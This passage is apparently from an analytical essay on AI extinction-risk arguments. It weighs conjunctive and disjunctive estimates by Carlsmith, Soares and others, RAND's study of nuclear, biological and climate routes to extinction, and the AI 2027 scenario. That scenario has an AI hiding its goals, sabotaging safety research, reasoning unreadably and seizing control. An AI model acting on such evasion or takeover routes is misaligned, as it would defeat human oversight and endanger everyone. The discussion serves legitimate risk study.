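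He grants part of the third charge. His first version had so many categories of "other" failure that they added up to 75%, and he had to correct it. But he thinks that going through the steps generally guards against the habit of underestimating how much can go wrong with a plan. He points out that businesses routinely multiply the share of customers who get through each step of a sale, and that this works much better than guessing the final figure.

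That defence works for sales because a business can measure each step on thousands of customers. Nobody can measure the steps to an AI takeover this way, so an error in a conditional estimate may never be noticed. But Yudkowsky's argument that the method is "doomed" rests on two examples, and Kaufman disputes one of them. Neither of them has counted how often chains of premises give probabilities that are too low.

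### Soares against Carlsmith

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, made the charge against Carlsmith directly. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he says that an author who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2^n, whatever the subject. Six steps give about 1.5% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two, close to their geometric mean, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps.

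Carlsmith's report anticipates this, warning that people may not update enough on earlier premises, that adding premises tends to lower the answer, and that the conclusion could be true even if some premises are false. As a check, he wrote a shorter version with three premises: the systems become possible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build (35%), and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, almost the same as before.

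This check is some evidence against Soares. An author who drifted to 50% at every step would have reached 12.5% with three steps. Carlsmith's probabilities average about 61% in the long version and 36% in the short one (taking geometric means), so he gave lower probabilities when each step covered more. But he admits that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and tried to keep his answers consistent. The short version therefore mainly shows that he stuck to 5%, not whether he first arrived at it because there were six premises.

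Soares assigns the six premises probabilities of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. For the three he gives 85%, 95% and 95%, or about 77%. He takes this gap as a sign that the longer chain has lowered his estimate too, and thinks the true figure is higher than either total.

Soares's total is over thirteen times Carlsmith's. The fifth premise contributes most to the gap, with Soares's 95% about 2.4 times Carlsmith's 40%, and the third is next at 2.25 times. So they disagree a good deal about whether AIs that did great damage would go on to win, the question on which physical means matter most. But if Soares adopted Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise, his total would still be 29%.

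Carlsmith replied in the same document that some arguments really are conjunctive. If someone predicts that on New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, you should break the prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities. He thinks the skill is to divide an argument where its real uncertainties lie. If a hidden cause links several steps, such as Trump being an unusually good campaigner, the forecaster should make that cause a premise and also allow for Trump winning the nomination without it.

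He suggests some causes that might link his premises, including very fast progress, general incompetence, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most things. Other premises seem unconnected to him, because he sees no obvious link between how hard it is to make AI safe and how soon it arrives. He doubts that the omitted routes, which skip a premise, account for close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If they accounted for half, the total would be about 10%, so they could explain only a small part of the gap between 5% and 69%.

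He did tell Soares that he was thinking of raising his probability for the fifth premise, because AIs may also tend to take over in worlds where they cause a trillion dollars of damage. That probability would have to rise from 0.40 to about 0.78 to bring the total above 10% if nothing else changed.

### Whether ordinary weapons give more warning

Soares's figure is also high because he thinks few AIs could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. His usual example of a weapon is a nanomachine that spreads undetected into everyone's bloodstream, and he notes that an AI with 90% of the design worked out doesn't have 90% of a weapon. An AI might therefore go from harmless to unstoppable with little in between, so people would never see the partial disaster that would have alarmed them.

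Carlsmith asked what else was on the list of frightening technologies. He wrote that without nanotechnology and biotechnology, stories in which an AI wins through persuasion, economic strength or captured conventional weapons "get harder to tell", particularly if the AI can't hack into anything it likes. In a summary of his replies, Soares named unlimited hacking, nanotechnology, biotechnology, direct manipulation of human minds and unknown tricks of physics as easily sufficient.

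Several of these mechanisms are exotic. Soares was among the most pessimistic writers on the subject, yet he didn't rest his case on means that already exist. Carlsmith, who took the danger seriously, found a case based on existing means less convincing. Yudkowsky likewise refused to replace nanobots with pandemics, though for a different reason.

The choice of weapon also affects how much warning people get. Conventional armies, power cuts and ordinary diseases can do anything from slight to terrible harm, so AIs that rely on them seem more likely to fail partway and reveal themselves. Carlsmith imagines an AI that crashes the financial system and attacks everyone with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people before others stop it by turning off the internet and destroying many computers. Afterwards, he would expect research bans and perhaps threats to bomb computing centres. Soares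 agrees that this might change minds, but thinks events are unlikely to fall within so narrow a range.

If nanotechnology is why he is right about that, replacing it with existing means weakens his reason for expecting no warning. Existing means could raise the chance that AIs have a workable weapon but lower the chance that their first attack succeeds. These effects push the probability of the fifth premise in opposite directions, so it may not change much.

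Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about how people would use a warning. Soares cites Covid, which cost trillions. He predicted that it would not lead governments to stop risky research on viruses. Carlsmith points to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that led to strict controls on nuclear power. Both are fair examples, and an AI disaster might resemble either.

### Survival as a chain

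Carlsmith also restated his argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe. Perhaps the systems won't be possible, or safe ones won't be much harder to build, or unsafe ones won't cause disaster. Any one of these is enough, and by his estimates, the probability that at least one holds is about 95%.

Soares was unimpressed, because this is the same argument in reverse. Giving each item a middling probability makes a list of routes look likely, just as it makes a chain of premises look unlikely. With six items at 50% each, the probability of at least one is 63 in 64. He wanted an argument in which survival required several steps, and he sketched one. For humanity to be alive in 2070, there must be at least 20 years to prepare, making AI safe must be fairly easy, and researchers must be competent and alert to the problem. As an illustration rather than his own estimate, he suggested that someone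 trying to sound uncertain might say 50%, 75% and 60%, which gives a 22.5% chance of survival.

Carlsmith found the sketch helpful and immediately questioned the word "need". People might survive with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. The effect is large. Suppose humanity survives for certain if all three conditions hold, and has an even chance otherwise. Then

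P(survival) = 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5 ≈ 0.61.

If the chance of survival is only 10% when a condition fails, the overall chance is about 30%. The product, 22.5%, is correct only if failing any one condition means certain death, and Soares's three percentages are no evidence of that.

In 2022 Soares set out a longer list of what must go right to avoid ruin. Conditions in the world have to allow a plan that uses AI to make things safe, and a leading developer has to know the plan and have time to carry it out. Researchers have to foresee every lethal technical problem. The developer's managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones, under pressure, without leaking the technology. Soares put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%, and called ruin disjunctive because a failure almost anywhere on the list would be enough to cause it.

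He also saw that he might be committing the fallacy in reverse. He wrote that the items are correlated, above all because the same world that mishandled Covid has to get each of them right. He accepted that adding items could not push the probability of survival below the probability that he was wrong about human competence. He didn't say what that second probability was, although his estimate depends heavily on it and adding items to the list doesn't help to find it.

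A commenter pointed out that Soares treated it as nearly certain that an early hostile AI would defeat humanity, but hadn't listed this as a premise. The reply was that human intelligence is poor compared with what is possible. The replier cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that overtook some 2,500 years of human play at the board game Go after about three days of practising against itself, but admitted that this is a strong hint rather than proof for work that depends on physical data. The example is also only about thinking. AlphaGo Zero never had to build a factory or keep a power station running, so its success is little evidence about whether an AI could win with the machines that exist.

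### Sotala's alternatives

Kaj Sotala's 2018 chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* starts with the familiar story in which one AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, escapes and conquers the world. Sotala replaces most parts of that story with lists of alternatives, but doesn't try to estimate a total probability.

| Part of the story | Familiar version | Alternatives in Sotala's chapter |
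| --- | --- | --- |
| How strong the AI must be | Able to dominate the world | Able to cause a catastrophe |
| How it becomes dangerous | Rapid self-improvement | One crucial skill, many AIs improving together, or a gradual transfer of power |
| How it gains freedom to act | It escapes | People release it or hand it control |
| How many AIs there are | One | Several |

The crucial skills include biological warfare, cyberwarfare and the manipulation of people. An AI might be brilliant at one of these and ordinary at the rest, so Sotala's version depends less on superintelligence than Yudkowsky's and is closer to an existing-means argument. People might release an AI for profit, out of ideology or because they wrongly believed it was safe, and security measures that stopped an AI from escaping wouldn't prevent this.

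An AI also doesn't have to wait until victory is certain, as many stories assume it must. If it expects its developers to shut it down or a rival to overtake it, a risky attack may be its best choice, though such attacks would fail more often.

Sotala's lists answer a critic who rejects the whole danger because rapid self-improvement seems far-fetched. They are weaker as an argument that AI could cause extinction, because he counts an event as catastrophic at about ten million deaths. A disease that killed ten million people and then died out would belong on his list, even though humanity would survive it. Someone who cites the chapter as evidence that there are many ways for everyone to die is claiming much more than Sotala concludes.

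His alternatives are also part of a chain of premises. However the AI gets free and whatever skill it uses, it must be dangerous, either hostile or indifferent, and uncontrolled, so the total probability can't be higher than the probability that all these conditions hold. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) likewise lists alternatives for only one step. It argues that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans, since its speed, its mathematical ability or any of several other advantages would be enough on its own. That may be a good reason to put this step at 95%, but not to raise the probabilities of the other steps.

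Long lists of routes can also mislead, because adding up the routes' probabilities adds up any overestimates. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that people rarely do this addition explicitly. They say that the case is disjunctive and leave the listener with the impression that so many routes must add up to a high probability. The unpacking effect would make the same list seem even more convincing.

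*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, addresses the stronger conclusion. It classifies events in which all or almost all humans die, and presents them as possibilities that people can work to prevent. This list suits the existing-means argument better than Sotala's, because every entry is at least meant to end in near-total death. But classifying these events doesn't show how likely they are, and even a complete taxonomy could consist entirely of very improbable ones.

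Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether the routes are separate. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk: Decisive and Accumulative*, she contrasts a sudden takeover with a slow build-up, in which AI-driven manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic disruption weaken society until some shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. None of these harms would be fatal alone, so someone listing them as independent routes would give each a probability near zero and miss the danger they pose together.

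Her hypothesis adds a route to the list, but the route is itself a conjunction. Several harms have to accumulate and reinforce one another, institutions have to fail to repair the damage, and a triggering event has to occur. Each part is easy to believe because it is familiar and needs no exotic mechanism or scheming AI. It is less clear that the result would be permanent. Societies have recovered from wars, plagues and depressions that struck together, and anyone arguing for irreversible collapse has to explain why societies wouldn't recover this time.

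### Survival stories

*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, lists ways humanity could survive AI rather than ways AI could destroy it. The paper begins with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that one premise is false, and the paper describes four ways one could be false. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming so powerful, or humanity might ban the research. Powerful AIs might have goals that lead them to spare us, or people might reliably detect and disable any that lack such goals.

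Humanity dies only if all four stories fail, so doom is now a chain and survival is a list. Carlsmith's report has the same arrangement, but in Soares's sketch survival was the chain. Any event can be written in either form, because "all of these happen" is the negation of "at least one of these fails". An author who calls doom disjunctive and one who calls it conjunctive may therefore be describing the same possibilities.

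The probability of doom, which requires all four stories to fail, depends on how likely each is to fail and whether the failures are correlated. If each story independently has a 50% chance of failing, the probability of doom is 0.5^4, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 66%. Suppose instead that there are two equally likely kinds of world, as in the example of the six stages. Each story fails with a probability of 90% in the incompetent kind and 10% in the competent kind. Each still fails half the time overall, but all four fail together about 33% of the time. Correlation of this kind answers the charge that Soares names too few disasters, but it also makes having several safeguards less reassuring than it looks.

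There are good reasons to expect some correlation. A government too weak to enforce a ban is probably also poor at supervising AI companies. Other links run the opposite way. A scientific obstacle that slows progress gives researchers more time to work on safety, but if a sudden breakthrough removes it, they have less time than anyone planned.

*What are the odds?* (2025), a commentary on the paper, objects to treating the four stories like layers in the standard "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, where a disaster has to pass through a hole in every layer. It argues that, because of how the layers are related, a person with no idea which outcome to expect should put doom higher than a first calculation suggests. Counting the outcomes is one way to see how this could happen. There are five: progress stalls, a ban holds, the AIs are friendly, people control them, or everyone dies. Someone who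 considers these equally likely puts doom at 20%, whereas giving each of the four layers an even chance of failing puts it at about 6%.

Neither figure is evidence about AI, because each depends on how the outcomes are divided. If "people control them" is split into control by companies and control by governments, equal shares put the probability of doom at about 17%. The commentary also stresses that nobody knows whether the set of possible outcomes is complete. That uncertainty doesn't automatically favour either side, because a missing outcome could be another way to survive or to die.

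None of the four stories includes the claim that the AI lacks the means to kill everyone. The phrase "extremely powerful" already covers that ability, so the question of weapons falls under the first premise. If an AI needed molecular machines to destroy humanity, progress could continue a long way and still stall short of the danger. If diseases, bombs and existing robots are enough, progress would have to stall earlier to avoid the danger, and a ban would have to cover weaker systems. How much earlier depends on what those weapons can do to a population spread across the planet.

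## RAND's test of whether existing means could cause extinction

Three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried to find out whether an AI could kill everyone by means that people already understand. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published their results in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer also described the project for general readers in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

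RAND's researchers tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. To test it, they took three dangers that people often call existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change) and worked out how an AI might exploit each one.

The RAND team counted an outcome as extinction only if everyone died, because even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. They set aside whether an AI would want this and asked only whether it could succeed. Karnofsky had asked the same question about defeating humanity, which is a much easier goal. For each danger, the team examined whether the physical effects could reach everyone and what capabilities an AI would need to cause them.

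One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but three failed ones wouldn't prove it, since an AI might use other means. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a scenario that would only probably work isn't enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

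### What RAND found for each weapon

The clearest negative result was for nuclear weapons. The report covers three ways AI might lead to their use: a government could include AI in its decision-making, an AI could deceive the people making the decisions, or it could take control without permission. The conclusion hardly depends on which of these happens. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. Fires in the most flammable places would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that there is "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

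The result for disease was less definite. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and to leave only 4,000 it would have to kill all but one person in two million. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* says that societies have recovered from pandemics that killed as much as half of the population, and that people can reasonably disagree about whether an engineered pandemic could cause extinction. Vermeer thinks a combination of designed pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that cut themselves off. He calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but the report neither shows that such a scenario is a likely extinction risk nor rules it out.

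Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction even if an AI accelerated it, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make far more powerful greenhouse gases, which stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year, would make all of Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear how AI would help to cause it.

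| Means | What the test allowed the AI to use | RAND's finding | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | The warheads that exist now | No plausible way to cause extinction | Too few warheads for so scattered a population |
| Disease | Newly designed pathogens | Not shown to be likely, but not ruled out | Communities that isolate themselves |
| Deliberate heating | Mass production of known gases | A true extinction threat, with AI's part in it unclear | Hiding production on that scale |

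RAND's tests differ in what they count as existing. For nuclear weapons, RAND counted the present stockpile. For heating, it counted gases that factories would still have to make, and for disease it allowed pathogens that nobody has yet designed, which makes that route partly exotic. The nuclear result might change if an AI could build warheads as freely as RAND assumed it could make gases. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) judges a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely with today's arsenals but much more likely with arsenals orders of magnitude bigger. Building those would take years and be very hard to hide, but it would need no new science.

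The report concludes that none of the three means would plausibly cause extinction unless somebody intended it, and that even then the attacker would have to overcome "significant constraints". Vermeer says that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI, though he doesn't completely rule it out. Neither statement quantifies the risk, and the study doesn't claim to prove that AI can't cause extinction.

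### Four conditions and how widely they apply

According to Vermeer, an AI's attempt at extinction would fail unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

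If he is right, these are shared preconditions, and the probability of extinction can't exceed the probability that an AI meets all four. If each condition had a 50% chance of being met, given the ones before it, that limit would be about 6%. A safeguard that reliably denied an AI any one of the four would block every weapon, whereas better security at missile bases would block only one.

Yudkowsky required that the AI can do without human workers because a competent AI would want to outlive humanity. RAND sets the same requirement for a different reason, which is that the AI would have to keep running until it had killed everyone. After enough deaths, the power stations and data centres would almost certainly shut down, and the AI with them, while isolated groups of people were still alive. So a pandemic might not be enough even for an AI that didn't care about its own survival.

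*Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the arguments that optimists and pessimists make about AI, and one of its optimists relies on this condition. This optimist expects superintelligence to arrive before AI can sustain itself, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out and some humans would survive. That is a good argument against an early attack, but it doesn't cover an AI that waits until robots can maintain it.

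The requirement that the AI be able to survive without human maintainers is less convincing for deliberate heating, because the gases would keep warming the planet long after the AI that released them had stopped working. The Sociable lists the report's minimum requirements for this scenario as large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the objective of extinction. Independence from human maintainers appears only in the general list. Vermeer explains the general requirement by saying that extinction would take follow-up actions after society began to collapse, but if enough gas were already in the air, there might be little left to do.

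AI wouldn't need the objective of extinction in every case either. RAND argues that nobody could heat the planet this much unintentionally, because it would mean hiding the work from human observers. That assumes the observers could still stop it. If AIs already controlled the world's industry, they might make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of their own projects, without wanting to kill anyone or needing to hide the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that AI can behave catastrophically without malice. Requiring an objective of extinction is more reasonable for an attack on a world that people still run.

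Vermeer accepts that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to, but he opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. His analysis of weapons can't settle how to weigh those benefits against the risks. He recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics. These measures would also protect people from human attackers, the kind of general defence Yudkowsky favoured in his 2008 chapter. They would help much less against an AI that could invent other means of attack.

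### What existing means have to be enough for

RAND tested one version of the claim that existing means suffice. People use the same words for two easier versions.

| Existing means are enough to ... | Who needs this |
| --- | --- |
| kill very many people | Sotala, who counts about ten million deaths as a catastrophe |
| disempower humanity | Karnofsky, whose AIs only have to defeat people, and anyone using existing means to support Carlsmith's fifth premise |
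| leave no survivors | Anyone who keeps Yudkowsky's conclusion that everybody dies but replaces his nanomachines with a pandemic |

Yudkowsky concludes in *AGI Ruin* that nobody survives, but he relies on an AI that can invent better weapons, so a shortage of warheads is no objection to his argument. RAND's findings matter most to people who took the advice to make his story more ordinary, because without invented weapons they have to explain how an AI would kill isolated survivors.

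Extinction can't be more probable than mass death or disempowerment, because it includes both. Either of those can happen without the other. A war could kill hundreds of millions of people and leave human governments in charge, while AIs might take control with few deaths. Karnofsky can therefore accept everything RAND found without changing his argument. Evidence that AI could help kill millions gives only limited support to a prediction of extinction.

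Sienicki and Sienicki also think that extinction needs its own argument, since people live far apart in different circumstances and some may adapt even after a global disaster. They distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment and from irreversible collapse, in which people may remain alive but can no longer restore a viable civilisation. Public estimates often blur these outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, to mean literal extinction while others include collapse or loss of control, so two people who both say 10% may have quite different views of what weapons can do.

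### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). The group objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three kinds of weapon. Its main argument, though, is that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want; they use enough force to end resistance. An AI could likewise take control first, the group argues, and then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

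The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. It killed 1,150 people, about one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' nine million inhabitants, and the country then surrendered. The example supports the claim that disempowerment can take far fewer deaths than extinction, but it omits that a German army was already fighting inside the country and that most people could expect to live if they surrendered. The occupation also ended after five years because other countries were still at war with Germany. An AI would have to hide any plan to kill those who surrendered and defeat everyone who might try to rescue them.

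A commenter thought the Observatory was changing the standard, since RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that could cause extinction. But the Observatory's route also ends in extinction, so it belongs on the list of alternatives, and RAND didn't examine it. An AI in control would no longer have to hide, and it would already have the factories and weapons. It would still need machines that could replace its last human workers. It would also need a reason to kill people who no longer threatened it, unless they died as a side effect of its other activities.

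A reply under the post, apparently from the Observatory, says that an AI in control would have billions of years, so it would not need to hurry. That time would matter only if the AI stayed in control and at some point wanted people dead. The Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it.

It makes a stronger point about nuclear weapons. By its account, the report treats two of the routes to nuclear use, deception and unauthorised control, as serious risks, and doesn't call them existential only because a single nuclear winter would be unlikely to kill everyone. RAND's most reassuring finding is thus that some people would probably survive, which is compatible with an AI causing the worst war in history.

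### Combining weapons and acting over years

RAND analysed its three weapons one at a time, but The Sociable quotes its researchers as saying that a capable adversary might combine methods. They said a disease wouldn't have to remain more than 99% lethal if a second weapon could hit the surviving population centres.

How much a second weapon adds depends on whether it kills the people who escaped the first. Suppose each of two weapons, used alone, would leave one person in a thousand alive, or about 8 million people. If surviving one makes no difference to the chance of surviving the other, using both would leave about 8,000, not far above the few thousand who Vermeer thinks could revive the species. But the same remote communities might be out of reach of both weapons, in which case about 8 million people would still survive. An attacker that could find and target the survivors might leave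 nobody, but it would have to keep working after the first attack had wrecked its power supply.

The claim that an AI kills everyone with two weapons together is a conjunction, since the AI must obtain both and make both work. But adding the combined attack to a list of alternative routes to extinction extends the list to cases in which neither weapon would have been enough alone.

Invented numbers show how these fit together. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of getting control of each of two weapons, independently. With one weapon it has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and with both it has a 20% chance. It gets exactly one weapon with probability 0.42 and both with probability 0.09, so

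P(extinction) = 0.42 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.20 ≈ 0.022.

If the AI could never use more than one weapon, the probability of extinction would be 0.51 × 0.01, or about 0.5%. Being able to combine them makes extinction more than four times as likely, although the AI will probably never have both. If a single skill such as hacking gave it either both weapons or neither, the probability would be 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. All of these figures assume that using one weapon doesn't make the other less effective. It might, since a nuclear war would stop much of the travel that spreads disease, and a failed first attack would make people more cautious.

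Repeated attacks over years would demand less of each weapon, but they would make extinction depend more heavily on an AI that can maintain itself for years without people. RAND warns that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so extinction could follow even if enough people survived at first. The danger would be greatest in the early generations. A group of 5,000 that grew by 1% a year would number over 700,000 after five centuries, and would presumably have spread out by then. A hostile AI could prevent this recovery if it was still running.

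### What the evidence on biology measures

Disease is the only one of RAND's three means with recent experimental evidence about AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading mid-2025 AI models with their safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

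The trial recorded nine successes, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but that interval also includes no effect. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. However, both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users' belief that the models were helping them declined during the trial.

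The mid-2025 models in the trial didn't turn beginners into competent virologists, though they may have helped a little. A hostile AI is a different case because it wouldn't be a beginner and could try to recruit experienced people. The models tested are also more than a year old.

Anthropic judges its newer models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that this threshold used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout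 a weapon's development. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, though the new wording seems harder to meet.

In July 2026 Anthropic treated its model Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had made the same judgement about Claude Mythos 5 in June, but in *Claude Fable 5* it called that judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also said there that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, Anthropic also placed the later Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, based on both automated tests and tests run by people.

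CB-1 is the threshold closest to the existing-means argument, and a model that reaches it is evidence that AI could help kill very many people. RAND's disease scenario is closer to CB-2 because it needs newly designed pathogens. Even passing CB-2 would show only that a model could help produce a weapon. Hong and colleagues measured whether beginners could finish laboratory tasks, and Anthropic assesses how much expertise its models can supply. Neither measures the chance of extinction, which RAND says also depends on whether an AI could reach communities that had isolated themselves and keep running after the people who maintained its power supply had died.

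## AI 2027 and a critic's counter-scenario

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story published a month before RAND's report, the AI builds its own industry first, so that it can hunt down isolated survivors and outlast its human maintainers. The story describes the next few years almost month by month and has two endings. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to write it. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to the group's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*.

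The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AIs mainly to speed up its own research. China steals one of them, Agent-2, in February 2027. By March Agent-3 is better than the best human programmers, and by September Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research. Agent-4 learned goals in training that OpenBrain didn't intend, and it quietly holds back research that might expose it. The safety team finds suggestive evidence of this, someone leaks their memo to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

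In the "race" ending of AI 2027, the oversight committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it instead of to OpenBrain, and Agent-5 wins over politicians and generals by being extremely useful to them. In 2028 the United States and China, each advised by its own AI, fill special economic zones with robot factories and weapons plants. The two AIs then propose a peace deal that replaces them both with a new AI, Consensus-1. It secretly serves the old AIs' goals, and in 2030 it kills humanity because people are in its way.

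In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes six to four the other way. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down, and build a less capable AI whose reasoning they can read, and humans remain in control.

### Which steps the warning needs

*AI 2027* is almost certainly false as a complete history, because hundreds of details would all have to be right. But its more general warning is that companies and countries racing one another could build AIs with the wrong goals, trust them for too long and lose control, and everyone could die. Much of the plot could change without affecting this warning.

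Kokotajlo and his colleagues point out some of the replaceable parts. In March 2027 Agent-3 begins to think in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that people can't read, instead of in English. They write that if this doesn't happen, AIs might learn an efficient artificial language or how to pass messages to each other in innocent-looking English. They accept that the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly honest English, which would make the story "importantly different and more optimistic". So neuralese is an illustrative detail, but the plot depends on people being unable to tell what the AIs are thinking.

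They treat persuasion similarly. Many readers would doubt that an AI could talk anyone into betraying their country, so Agent-5 never does this. It does ordinary lobbying, and they say the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at lobbying as a typical corporate lobbyist.

| Step in the race ending | Does the warning need it? |
| --- | --- |
| Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | No, though a later date would give people longer to prepare |
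| China steals Agent-2 | No, since the race could have other causes |
| AIs develop goals that leave no room for people | Yes |
| Nobody can read the AIs' reasoning | Very nearly, but neuralese is only one possible cause |
| Officials go on trusting the AIs | Yes, until the AIs can defend themselves |
| Rival AIs make a deal | Only if there are rivals of similar strength |
| Robots can run an economy | Yes, if the AI means to outlive humanity |
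| Engineered diseases and drones | No, any sufficient weapon would do |

Consensus-1 kills most people with engineered diseases and sends drones after the survivors, including those in bunkers and on submarines. These are existing means only in a loose sense. Biological weapons, drones and factories are familiar, and the attack doesn't need molecular machines, but the diseases are new and the drones come from an industry that a superintelligence designed and spent two years expanding.

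The industry matters more than the weapons. By 2029 in the story, everybody knows the AIs could overpower humanity if they chose to. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review giving one researcher's opinions rather than the institute's, expresses doubt that such an AI would need a biological weapon. It could use ordinary robots, or breed people into something tamer than pets. Breeding people this way would end human control without killing everyone, so it supports a weaker conclusion than the story's.

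The order of events also meets Yudkowsky's objection to pandemics, that a competent AI wouldn't kill the workers it depended on. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander likewise explains that a hostile AI could attack as early as 2030 because by then it would have automated enough of the economy to survive alone. But this requires humans to fail to notice or stop the AI for about three years, from the autumn of 2027 to the middle of 2030.

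### Why they were so specific

Yudkowsky had declined to predict what a superintelligence would do and offered only a lower bound. Kokotajlo and his colleagues, by contrast, say their project would have lost much of its value if they had stopped at the claim that a very intelligent AI would find some way to win. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and found that having to say what happened next helped them see connections they had missed.

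They also wanted others to be able to check their predictions later. They offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios and invited critics to branch off where the story first seemed to go wrong. Alexander hoped it would make their timeline feel plausible, "or at least get people talking specifics about why they disagree".

Getting people to disagree about specifics is a better use of detail than making a timeline feel plausible. A vivid story can make a timeline feel plausible without evidence, as the experiments on the conjunction fallacy showed. To prompt disagreement, the story only has to be clear enough for someone to say which part is wrong.

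None of this required them to think the whole story likely, and they didn't give it a probability. They call it a "best guess" but also say it is one of many possible futures, and they compare the task to predicting a third world war. According to a note from November 2025, 2027 was their most likely single year for human-level AI when they published, and their medians were somewhat later. Alexander writes that Kokotajlo's median for the explosion in AI abilities had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, and that he and other members of the team expected it even later. Alexander suggests thinking of the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario".

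If, as that phrase implies, only one future in five moves at least this fast, the probability of the full story can't be above 20%. It must be far lower, because the story also specifies a theft, a leak, a committee vote and a peace treaty. The 20% is the probability of moving at least this fast, so it doesn't limit the probability that AI kills everyone by some other date.

### Too smooth to be realistic

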